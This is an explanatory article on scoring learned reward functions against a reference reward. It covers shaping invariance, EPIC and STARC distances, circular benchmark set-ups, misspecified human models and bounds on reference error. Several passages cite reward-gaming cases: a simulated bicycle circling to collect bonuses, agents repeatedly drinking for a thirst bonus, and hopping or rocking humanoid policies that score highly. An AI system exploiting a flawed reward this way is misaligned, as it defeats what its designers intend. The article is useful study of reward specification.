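# Scoring a learned reward by its distance from a reference reward: circularity, errors in the reference, and the gap to policy quality

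## What it means to score a learned reward against a reference

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function. A programmer can write one for chess in a line, but nobody quite knows how to write one for cleaning a table. For tasks like that, researchers often fit a reward function to human data instead, which is called reward learning.

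The fitted function, or *learned reward*, may be wrong, so someone has to evaluate it. One common way is to measure how close it is to another reward function, the *reference reward*, which is treated as correct. The reference reward may differ from the *true reward*, the function that expresses what the people concerned want. Nobody has direct access to the true reward, except in benchmarks that researchers construct for the purpose.

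### A robot with a dirty cup

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, given here in the notation of *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The discounted return of a trajectory is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so later rewards count for less, and J(π) is the average discounted return of policy π. An optimal policy has the highest J. Regret is the gap in J, under the true reward, between a better policy (usually an optimal one) and the policy the system follows.

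Suppose a household robot starts in the hall holding a dirty cup. It can put the cup on the floor, walk to the kitchen and load the dishwasher, or walk to the study and leave the cup on the desk. Each of these ends the episode. The owner's true reward is 10 for the dishwasher, 5 for the desk, 1 for the floor and 0 for walking, with γ = 0.9. The dishwasher route returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the desk route 4.5, and the floor 1. The best return is 9, so a robot that always chooses the desk has a regret of 4.5, and one that always chooses the floor has a regret of 8.

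### Learning the reward from demonstrations and comparisons

If the owner cannot write those numbers down, they could instead demonstrate the task by carrying cups to the dishwasher. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense, but many functions fit. If the rewards for desk and floor were swapped, the dishwasher would still be the best choice, so flawless demonstrations cannot distinguish the two functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much each kind of data could reveal about the reward function, even in unlimited quantity. A demonstrator who sometimes errs, and errs less often when the mistake loses more reward, is more informative than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake indicates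 how much reward it loses.

The owner could also compare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each choice as a noisy reading of an underlying score:

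P(first preferred to second) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, and the predicted probability depends only on the difference between them. The model has the same form as the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Fitting adjusts the reward function to make the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is far better.

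With discounted returns for G, the dishwasher beats the desk by 4.5, and the model predicts that the owner prefers the dishwasher 98.9% of the time. Real choices may not follow this curve. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call the model's assumption limiting. When a language model supplied the labels, they instead used a noiseless rule that always labels the option with the higher return as preferred.

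### Different numbers, same behaviour

Two reward functions can look very different and still produce the same robot behavior. Positive scaling and potential shaping both change the reward without changing the behavior. Under positive scaling, multiplying every reward by 3 triples every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The table shows a reward shaped with Φ = 2 in the hall, 10 in the kitchen and 20 in the study, and then tripled.

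| | True reward | Shaped | Shaped and tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Load the dishwasher | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to study | 0 | 16 | 48 |
| Leave cup on desk | 5 | −15 | −45 |
| Put cup on floor | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| **Return: dishwasher** | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| **Return: desk** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| **Return: floor** | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The shaped reward gives nothing for loading the dishwasher and 16 for walking into the study, but the dishwasher route still ranks first. The added terms cancel along any route because, after discounting, the robot loses on leaving each room what it gained on entering. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is −2 here and the same for every route. Shaping therefore leaves the regret for choosing the desk at 4.5. Tripling the reward raises that regret to 13.5, so a regret figure means little unless the reward's scale is known.

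Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these two changes always preserve the optimal policies, and that any other change can fail to preserve them in some environment. The classic example is a bonus meant to help. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on that result, describes a bicycle on a short track that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move forward earns a bonus of 3 points, a step forward followed by a step back nets +2 − 1 = +1, so with no discounting the rider does best by going back and forth forever. If the 3 points instead come from a potential that rises along the track, the step back loses 4 points, and the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem when they rewarded a simulated bicycle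 for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

Even subtracting a constant from every reward can change which outcome is best. If each step of the cup task loses 10, the returns become −10 for the dishwasher, −14.5 for the desk and −9 for the floor. The floor now has the highest return because it ends the episode after a single deduction. In a process that never ends, the same shift would be harmless, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat it there as a special case of shaping. They call two rewards equivalent when positive scaling and shaping alone can turn one into the other. Within one fixed environment, if an action can lead to several next states, one can also safely move reward between those outcomes as long as the average for the action stays the same.

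Subtracting one reward's values from the other's is therefore a poor way to grade a learned reward. The first and last columns of the table differ by as much as 50 in a single row, yet they rank the three routes identically. Multiplying the true reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two versions that differ by at most 0.2 in any entry, but the second sends the robot to the floor. Gleave and colleagues designed their EPIC distance to ignore shaping and scaling, and later distances refine the idea.

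If the owner compares only whole episodes, no amount of data will distinguish the rewards in the table's first two columns, because the gaps between returns are equal and both rewards therefore predict the same choices. Comparing fragments does distinguish them. Asked to choose between just walking into the kitchen and just walking into the study, an owner with the true reward is indifferent, while the shaped reward implies a near-certain preference for the study. Comparisons reveal the reward's scale only through how often the owner makes mistakes. Under the tripled reward, the owner would wrongly pick the desk over the dishwasher about once in 730,000 comparisons instead of once in 91. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the choices of a person who never makes mistakes reveal only the order of the options, not how far apart they are.

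### Why compare rewards directly

Most evaluators before 2020 used the *rollout method*, which trains a policy on the learned reward and then examines what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues objected that training a policy often takes a lot of compute, and that when the policy behaves badly, the evaluator cannot tell whether the learned reward was wrong or the training failed to optimise a good one. They also objected that good behaviour is evidence only about the test environment, where a bad reward may happen to produce it. Checking the learned reward on held-out data takes less compute, but a policy in training drifts towards situations that the data did not contain. A direct comparison of two reward functions needs no policy training, and it can include transitions that no current policy would make.

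It does need a second reward function.

### What serves as the reference

In simulated robotics and video games, the reference reward usually comes with the environment, because whoever built the benchmark wrote a reward in code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for having language models write reward functions, uses "reference reward" in this sense. Many papers call it the ground truth. It is easy to compute for any transition and remains the usual choice. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) both report EPIC distance from it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) measures how similarly the learned reward and the environment's reward rank a set of trajectories, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its method scores 0.63 on a task where a simulated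 humanoid must stand, against 0.35 for the best rival, but on a running task it scores 0.60 against a rival's 0.88. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same measure on 500 trajectories in each of three simulated problems: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving.

Where no such code exists, Gleave and colleagues proposed that the makers of a benchmark fit a reward function once, to a large human dataset. Everyone else would score their learned rewards against it, including rewards learned from smaller or different datasets. The makers would pay for the human data only once, and later comparisons would add almost no expense. Gleave and colleagues called this substitute a "proxy", but that word more often means the reward on which a policy trains, so *stand-in reference* is a safer name. The stand-in is also a learned reward, so it has errors of its own.

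A *gold reward model* stands in for human labellers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises too hard against an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then used the gold model to score the policies optimised against them. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition and does not test how well they agree with human judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names this setup as the closest empirical predecessor of its own work.

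Finally, the reference may be a collection of judgements rather than a function, such as that one answer is better than another or that a step helped. The evaluator then counts how often the learned reward agrees with these judgements, which can come from people or models. For computer-use tasks, *RLAnything* (2026) has a stronger model assess each step eight times and takes the majority vote as the correct label. Human judges sometimes disagree. In a small study for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated videos of simulated robots. Their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally.

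### Two questions for the evaluator

Anyone who reports closeness to one of these references has to say how good the reference is. The same study gives a reason to doubt even rewards that experts wrote by hand. On HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place, and both got comparable scores. A learned reward that matched this reference perfectly would also give these policies high scores.

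The evaluator also has to say what closeness to the reference implies for a policy trained on the learned reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes a basic mismatch in the method, which is that people fit the reward function to comparisons of trajectories but then use it to train an agent, and the agent may be suboptimal as a result. In the cup example, this can happen even when the reference is the true reward. Suppose one learned reward is exactly right about the kitchen and the study but gives 20 for putting the cup on the floor. A check limited to trips to those two rooms would find no error, but the robot trained on this reward leaves the cup on the floor, with a regret of 8. Suppose another learned reward is right everywhere except that it gives −1,000 for the desk. It is much further from the true reward than the first, yet the robot trained on it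 loads the dishwasher every time.

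## Checking where the reference came from

Before computing any distance, an evaluator should find out who wrote the reference reward and whether it also produced the learner's training labels. If a simulator produced the labels, the evaluator should also check whether the learner assumes the same model of human choice as the simulator. If the reference produced the labels, a good score mostly shows that the learner can reproduce the reference. If the reference and the learned reward only share an assumption about people, they may agree because they make the same mistake. Both are cases of *circular evaluation*, in which the set-up guarantees some of the agreement.

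### The benchmark loop

A common way to test reward learning uses the same reward function to generate the training data and to score the result. A researcher chooses a reward function and writes a program that answers questions, or demonstrates the task, as a person with that reward supposedly would. The learner trains on the program's output, and the researcher then measures how far the learned reward is from the chosen one.

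Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review how this works in research on human-robot interaction. The user's reward is usually a weighted sum of features of the robot's path, such as its length or how close it passes to people. Nobody knows a real user's weights, so researchers simulate the user. They sample a set of hidden weights, generate the user's answers from a model of behaviour, and compare what the robot learned with the hidden weights. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the simulated person designs rewards instead of labelling behaviour, but one fixed set of weights is again used both to simulate the person and as the standard.

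Gleave and colleagues used a circular set-up to test their EPIC distance in a simulated maze, and their appendix records every use of the reference. They used it to label the data for two learning methods, one that fits reward values directly and one that fits comparisons. For adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations, they trained an expert policy on the reference nine times and took demonstrations from the run that earned the most reference reward. They then ran AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest return under the reference. They acknowledged that this last choice favours AIRL, but pointed out that they were testing distances, not learning algorithms. The set-up is reasonable for that purpose, but the results are not evidence that a method learns human preferences.

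Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a notation that makes the limits of the loop easy to see. Let R* be the reward behind the data, g the process that actually turns a reward into behaviour, and f the process that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R*)

In the benchmark loop, the researcher chooses both R* and g. If they choose g = f, then R_h = R* solves the equation for any R*. If the researcher in the cup example mistakenly assigns a reward of 20 to putting the cup on the floor, the simulated owner prefers the floor, the learner learns that preference, and the distance is near zero, even though the real owner doesn't want the cup there. The distance can also miss errors in the model f. If the simulator and the learner both assume that people usually choose the worse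 option, the learner still recovers R*, but it would get a real owner's preferences backwards.

So the loop tests whether an algorithm can recover a reward from finite data when its model of the human is right. It can't test whether that model or the fixed reward is right.

### Many rewards fit the same data

Even when g = f, the equation usually has many solutions that fit the data equally well. This is called *partial identifiability*, and how much it matters depends on what those solutions have in common.

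Many papers assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means fewer mistakes. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to values. For such a demonstrator, all the rewards in a group rank every policy the same way in that environment, so it makes little difference which one the learner returns. The same is true of the maximal causal entropy model, in which the demonstrator gives up some reward to keep its actions random. If the demonstrator is always optimal, the groups are wider, as with the swapped rewards for desk and floor. Skalse and Abate also show that none of these models guarantees the right optimal policies once the robot moves to an environment with different dynamics or a different discount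 rate.

A stand-in reference is also just one of a group of rewards that fit the human data equally well, and the fitting algorithm's defaults determined which one it produced. If the learned reward comes from the same kind of network with the same defaults, it will tend towards the same reward, and the two will agree on questions that no human answered. A learner with different defaults may fit the human data equally well and still get a worse score.

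### When the model of the human is wrong

Outside the simulator, f and g differ. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human data and data synthesised from the standard models. The amount of harm this causes depends on the kind of error.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can rank all policies correctly even if its value of β is completely wrong. It still finds the right optimal policies if the real person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator is not robust to any error, and none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics. These results concern exact agreement, and in 2022 the two researchers presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking.

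A small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in the reward with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They proved that no matter how small the error in the discount rate is, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of errors in the assumed dynamics. This is a practical concern because published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

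In the cup example, suppose the owner plans with a discount rate of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. The learner could settle on a reward that gives 9 for entering the kitchen and 0 for loading the dishwasher, −885.5 for entering the study and 1,000 for leaving the cup on the desk, and 1 for the floor. At 0.89, the kitchen, desk and floor routes return 9, 4.5 and 1. These match the owner's returns, so this reward predicts the owner's choices perfectly, including mistakes. At 0.9, the desk route returns −885.5 + 900 = 14.5, so a robot that plans with the correct rate takes the cup to the study.

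A small error in the observed behaviour can do even more harm. An owner who very slightly prefers the dishwasher to the floor behaves almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers the floor, because both choose each option about half the time. But their rewards rank the options in opposite orders, so a distance that ignores scale puts them far apart. Skalse and Abate proved that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the learned reward by almost the maximum possible distance.

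Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also proved a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any data set, they could construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible value. The construction raises the demonstrator's action probabilities only in tiny windows around the recorded actions (by a factor of a billion in their example) and only for certain rewards. Real people's biases have no reason to follow this pattern, so Hong and colleagues considered the case unlikely in practice.

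Their good news is a bound. Write θ* for the parameters of the true reward, θ̃ for the learned ones, π* for the person's real policy and π̃ for the assumed one. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Hong and colleagues average it over the states the person visits. Under the bound, improving the model of the human shrinks the worst error the learner can make. The bound holds if both policies are strongly log-concave in the parameters, with the constant c measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the reward for chocolate goes up. Most people would behave this way, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

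They then tested this in small grid worlds, where simulated demonstrators either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards. They also collected trajectories from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad that lay off to one side. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the learner's assumed model of the player step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the learned reward fell as the model improved, with no sudden failures.

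In each of these tests the learner had to find one unknown number, either the size of the goal's reward or the position of the pad. That leaves hardly any room for several equally good answers, and the theory assumes a unique true parameter. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption and to squared error, under which two rewards with opposite rankings can be close. Both sets of results can still be true, because the optimistic bound suits a small, well-chosen family of rewards, while the pessimistic theorems allow any reward, including the one with 1,000 for the desk. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. A large neural network is probably closer to the pessimistic case.

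When learning a reward from people's behavior, knowing which mistakes they make seems to matter more than whether they make them. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational people in random decision processes and a driving task. Always assuming Boltzmann rationality made the learned reward far worse than any differences between the kinds of irrationality did. In one grid world, a person who sees at most four steps ahead goes for a nearby reward because the better one is out of sight. A learner that models the person as seeing both infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much.

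The learner apparently cannot infer both the reward and the human model, meaning the way people act on the reward, from a single data set without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), whose result Skalse and Abate summarise, showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both.

Comparisons have the same problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's flaws are easier to spot next to B. The majority is right on every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their average win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A, so B ranks first no matter how many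 labels are collected. Xing found inconsistencies of this general kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They were too large to be sampling noise, and no set of scores could reproduce them.

This makes evaluation circular even without a simulator. Suppose a benchmark's makers fit a stand-in reference to such votes with the Bradley-Terry model, and another team fits a reward to fresh votes from similar people with the same model. Both rewards put B first, and the distance between them is close to zero even though both are wrong about the best answer.

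### References that people wrote by hand

An expert who writes the reference directly avoids errors of inference, but may still write down the wrong thing. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers that trained simulated cars. At least 13 of them included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping would have been a safe way to give hints. However, when they looked closely at eight of the papers with hints, they found that none separated the hints from the outcomes that mattered or discussed whether the hints were safe.

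They also compared the total reward for two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. Nine papers had enough detail for this calculation, and in seven of them the trip with the crash had the higher total.

The other two failed a stricter test, which asks how much risk of a crash a reward will accept before staying parked scores better. Take a hypothetical reward of 10 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing halfway. Driving and parking score equally when 90% of trips succeed, since 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. That works out at nine and a half trips' worth of driving per crash, or 95 km. By this measure, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the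 nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

A heavy penalty for crashing can teach a policy that still drives badly never to move, which is a case for a lighter penalty in training. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it as the driving improves, without changing the reward that defines the task. An evaluator has even less reason to use a light penalty, since no policy needs to learn from a reward used only to score other rewards.

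Designers often arrive at these rewards by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the numbers. All eight groups of authors who described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, as had 92% of the 24 experts surveyed for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). This risks fitting the reward to one learning algorithm as much as to the task.

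Booth and colleagues studied this in a toy problem called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The designer's reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers ranked 5,196 such rewards by how well the resulting agents scored. When they changed the discount rate, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones.

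They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not do the task. Many had judged how good each situation was on its own, but a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if the bonus for not being thirsty is large enough, the agent does best to stand by the water and keep drinking.

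A reward's record of producing good agents is weak evidence that it would make a good reference, unless the agents came from several different algorithms. An evaluator can run most of the checks in Knox and colleagues without training anything. For example, the evaluator can check whether the reward's totals rank two outcomes the way everyone does, and can look for hints about how to behave, missing concerns and double counting. The evaluator also needs the discount rate, the length of a time step and the rules for ending an episode. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave all of these along with the reward.

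A reference reward that passes this check may still be reliable only in the situations its author considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a hand-written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular training situations in mind. If a learned reward disagrees with the reference about a kind of terrain the designer never considered, the learned reward may be the better guide to what the designer wants.

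### What synthetic references are good for

Researchers still have good reasons to use synthetic references. They are cheap. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the method that fits comparisons trained for five million time steps and the one that fits reward values trained for ten million, far more than anyone could pay people to label. They also make tests repeatable, because every algorithm can face the same simulated user and anyone can run the test again.

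They also help to isolate failures of the algorithm. With transitions from a random policy, fitting reward values directly gave an EPIC distance of 0.036 from the reference, and fitting comparisons gave 0.069. The two versions of AIRL had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, even after the favourable selection. No human was involved, so human inconsistency can't explain AIRL's larger distances. One complication is that AIRL assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator, and the expert policy may not have matched that exactly. But a method that does this badly with a clean simulated expert is unlikely to do better with people.

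An evaluator can make the test less circular by giving the simulator a different model of the human from the one the learner assumes, as Hong and colleagues did with their short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators. This keeps most of these advantages, including a known reference and labels that take little effort to produce. The evaluator can also measure how quickly the learned reward gets worse as the difference between the two models grows. The evaluator still has to ask people whether the fixed reward is what they want. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe measures that need no reference reward, only a user's answers to a held-out set of choices, but the result then depends on which choices the evaluator included.

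## Working out how far errors in the reference distort the score

Once an evaluator knows that a reference is imperfect, the next job is to work out how much its errors could change the score. Gleave and colleagues gave a short argument that an imperfect stand-in can still be useful. Suppose the makers of a benchmark have fitted a stand-in P after a limited number of queries to the true reward R, and have established that P is within some distance ε of R. Anyone can then score a learned reward A against P and add ε:

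D(A,R) ≤ D(A,P) + ε

The inequality is correct, but ε is often large enough to obscure the differences between learned rewards, and nobody can measure ε without using R.

### Deriving the bound

The argument requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that the distance from A to R is never more than the distance from A to P plus the distance from P to R. EPIC satisfies this. It removes shaping from both rewards and then takes the Pearson distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.707, and exact opposites 1.

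To see why the inequality holds, rescale each reward to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call the results Z_A and Z_P. Their squares each average 1 and their product averages ρ, so

average of (Z_A − Z_P)² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 4D²

D is therefore half the root-mean-square gap between the rescaled rewards. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that such gaps behave like straight-line distances, so D does too.

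The same inequality gives a lower limit. Since D(A,P) can't exceed D(A,R) + ε, the true distance D(A,R) is at least D(A,P) − ε. A learned reward A is then certain to be closer to the truth than a rival B if A's upper limit is below B's lower limit, which gives the condition for a safe ranking:

D(A,P) + 2ε < D(B,P)

All these distances must use the same transitions with the same weights. If the makers measured ε on one set and a user scores A on another, adding the two numbers doesn't give a valid bound.

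The condition is hard to meet when both rewards are good. Suppose the maze distances, 0.036 for fitting reward values and 0.069 for fitting comparisons, had been measured from a stand-in. Their ranking would be safe only if ε were below about 0.016, which means a correlation of more than 0.999 between P and R. An ε of 0.25, or a correlation of about 0.87, would be enough to show that the comparison method beats the better version of AIRL, whose distance is 0.57. A stand-in fitted to human data could plausibly be that accurate, which would let us tell a decent reward from a terrible one but probably not rank two decent ones.

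### Four places to leave a cup

Suppose the household robot now chooses in a single step between the dishwasher, the desk, the floor and the bin. The true reward R is (3, 2, 1, 0), in that order. The stand-in P is (2, 3, 1, 0), because whoever built it swapped the top two. With equal weight on the four outcomes, both rewards have a mean of 1.5 and squared deviations that sum to 5. The products of their deviations sum to 4, so ρ = 4/5 = 0.8 and ε = √0.1 ≈ 0.316.

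| Learned reward | Values | Distance from P (the score) | Distance from R (the truth) | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.316 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of P | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.316 | 1 |
| Floor and bin swapped | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Skewed | 0.8, 3.4, 1.2, 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.949 | 1 | 3 |

The copy of P gets a perfect score, yet a robot acting on it leaves the cup on the desk and loses 1 unit of true reward. The true reward and the skewed reward, which ranks the dishwasher third, both score 0.316. The reward with the floor and the bin swapped scores worse than all three, even though it is exactly as far from the true reward as the copy is and a robot acting on it makes the right choice.

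None of this violates the bound. With 2ε = 0.632, the safe-ranking condition holds for only one of the ten possible pairs, guaranteeing that the copy of P is closer to the true reward than the reversed reward is. The condition fails even for the true reward and its reverse, because the two sides of the inequality are exactly equal.

### A tighter bound from angles

Angles do somewhat better. As *When is correlation transitive?* explains, the correlation of two standardised variables is an inner product, so one can picture each reward as an arrow of length 1 and the correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives the spherical law of cosines for three such arrows. If a is the angle between A and P, b the angle between P and R, and c the angle between A and R, then

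cos c = cos a cos b + cos γ sin a sin b

Here γ is the corner at P of the triangle that the tips of the three arrows form on a sphere. The worst case is cos γ = −1, when A lies on the far side of P from R. That gives

ρ(A,R) ≥ ρ(A,P)ρ(P,R) − √((1 − ρ(A,P)²)(1 − ρ(P,R)²))

If A correlates at 0.9 with the reference and the reference correlates at 0.9 with the truth, A's correlation with the truth is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. With two correlations of 0.8 the minimum is 0.28, which is exactly what the skewed reward has. With two of 0.7 it is −0.02, so the learned reward might be slightly worse than noise. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the general rule that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1, and for two correlations of 0.7 the sum is 0.98.

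Angles also improve the safe-ranking test. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of 36.9°, and A is certain to beat B if A's angle from P is smaller than B's by more than twice that. In the table, this test shows that the other four rewards all beat the reversed one, but it still can't order those four.

### The reference error has to come from somewhere

So far we have taken ε as given. But ε is the distance from P to R, so measuring it requires R, the true reward that P was meant to replace. The makers could compare P with a second, better stand-in, but they would then need to know that stand-in's error, and the same problem would recur until somebody asked the people concerned.

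Asking people for the reference rewards is slow. Gleave and colleagues made about 16.8 million reward queries to estimate an EPIC distance by sampling in their quick setting, and about 1.07 billion in the full one. A program handles the quick setting in seconds, but a person answering one query a second without sleeping would need 194 days. Most of the queries go into removing shaping, because the method averages each sampled transition against thousands of others. If the reward depends only on the state the robot reaches, that step isn't needed and far fewer queries are enough.

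Fewer labels mean more sampling error, however. With 100 labelled transitions and a measured correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, which gives a range of 0.26 to 0.38 for ε. A cautious benchmark designer would publish the upper figure. They would also measure ε on transitions that weren't used to fit P, since P will seem more accurate than it is on the ones that were.

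The makers' figure holds only for the kinds of transitions they asked about. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) describe a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable combinations of start, action and end, of which an agent that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400. They treat the reward as undefined on unsampled transitions and note that these gaps can distort EPIC's averages.

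Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the maze's own reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the maze's reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes and 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random movement. If Mirage were the stand-in, makers who checked only the expert's routes would publish an ε of practically zero.

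### Independent errors and shared errors

The bounds above assume the worst about how the errors of A and P are related. In practice the relationship may be harmless. Applying the law of cosines again, this time with the angle at R, gives

ρ(A,P) = ρ(A,R)ρ(P,R) + κ√((1 − ρ(A,R)²)(1 − ρ(P,R)²))

Here κ is the correlation between the errors in A and P, meaning the parts that R doesn't explain. If κ is 0 for every learned reward, using the reference in place of R multiplies all their correlations by the same factor, ρ(P,R). Two correlations of 0.7 then give 0.49 instead of −0.02. The scores look worse than they should but stay in the right order, and an evaluator who knows the factor can divide it out.

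If κ differs between learned rewards, their order can change. The copy of P and the reward with the floor and bin swapped both correlate at 0.8 with the truth. The copy has the same errors as the reference, so κ = 1 and it scores 0. The other reward has a κ of about −0.11 and scores 0.447. Their scores differ only because they make different mistakes. Circular evaluation is worse than evaluation with a noisy reference because a learned reward with the same sources as the reference tends to have a high κ.

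The same holds for yes-or-no judgements. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two judges who check claims that are in fact false. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of these claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges that accept 10% and 5% of false claims will both accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and 5% if the less accurate judge makes every error the more accurate one makes. Disagreement exposes 90% of the more accurate judge's errors in the first case and none in the second. The judges' error rates are the same in both cases, so knowing the accuracy of a learned reward and a reference isn't enough to determine how reliable their agreement is.

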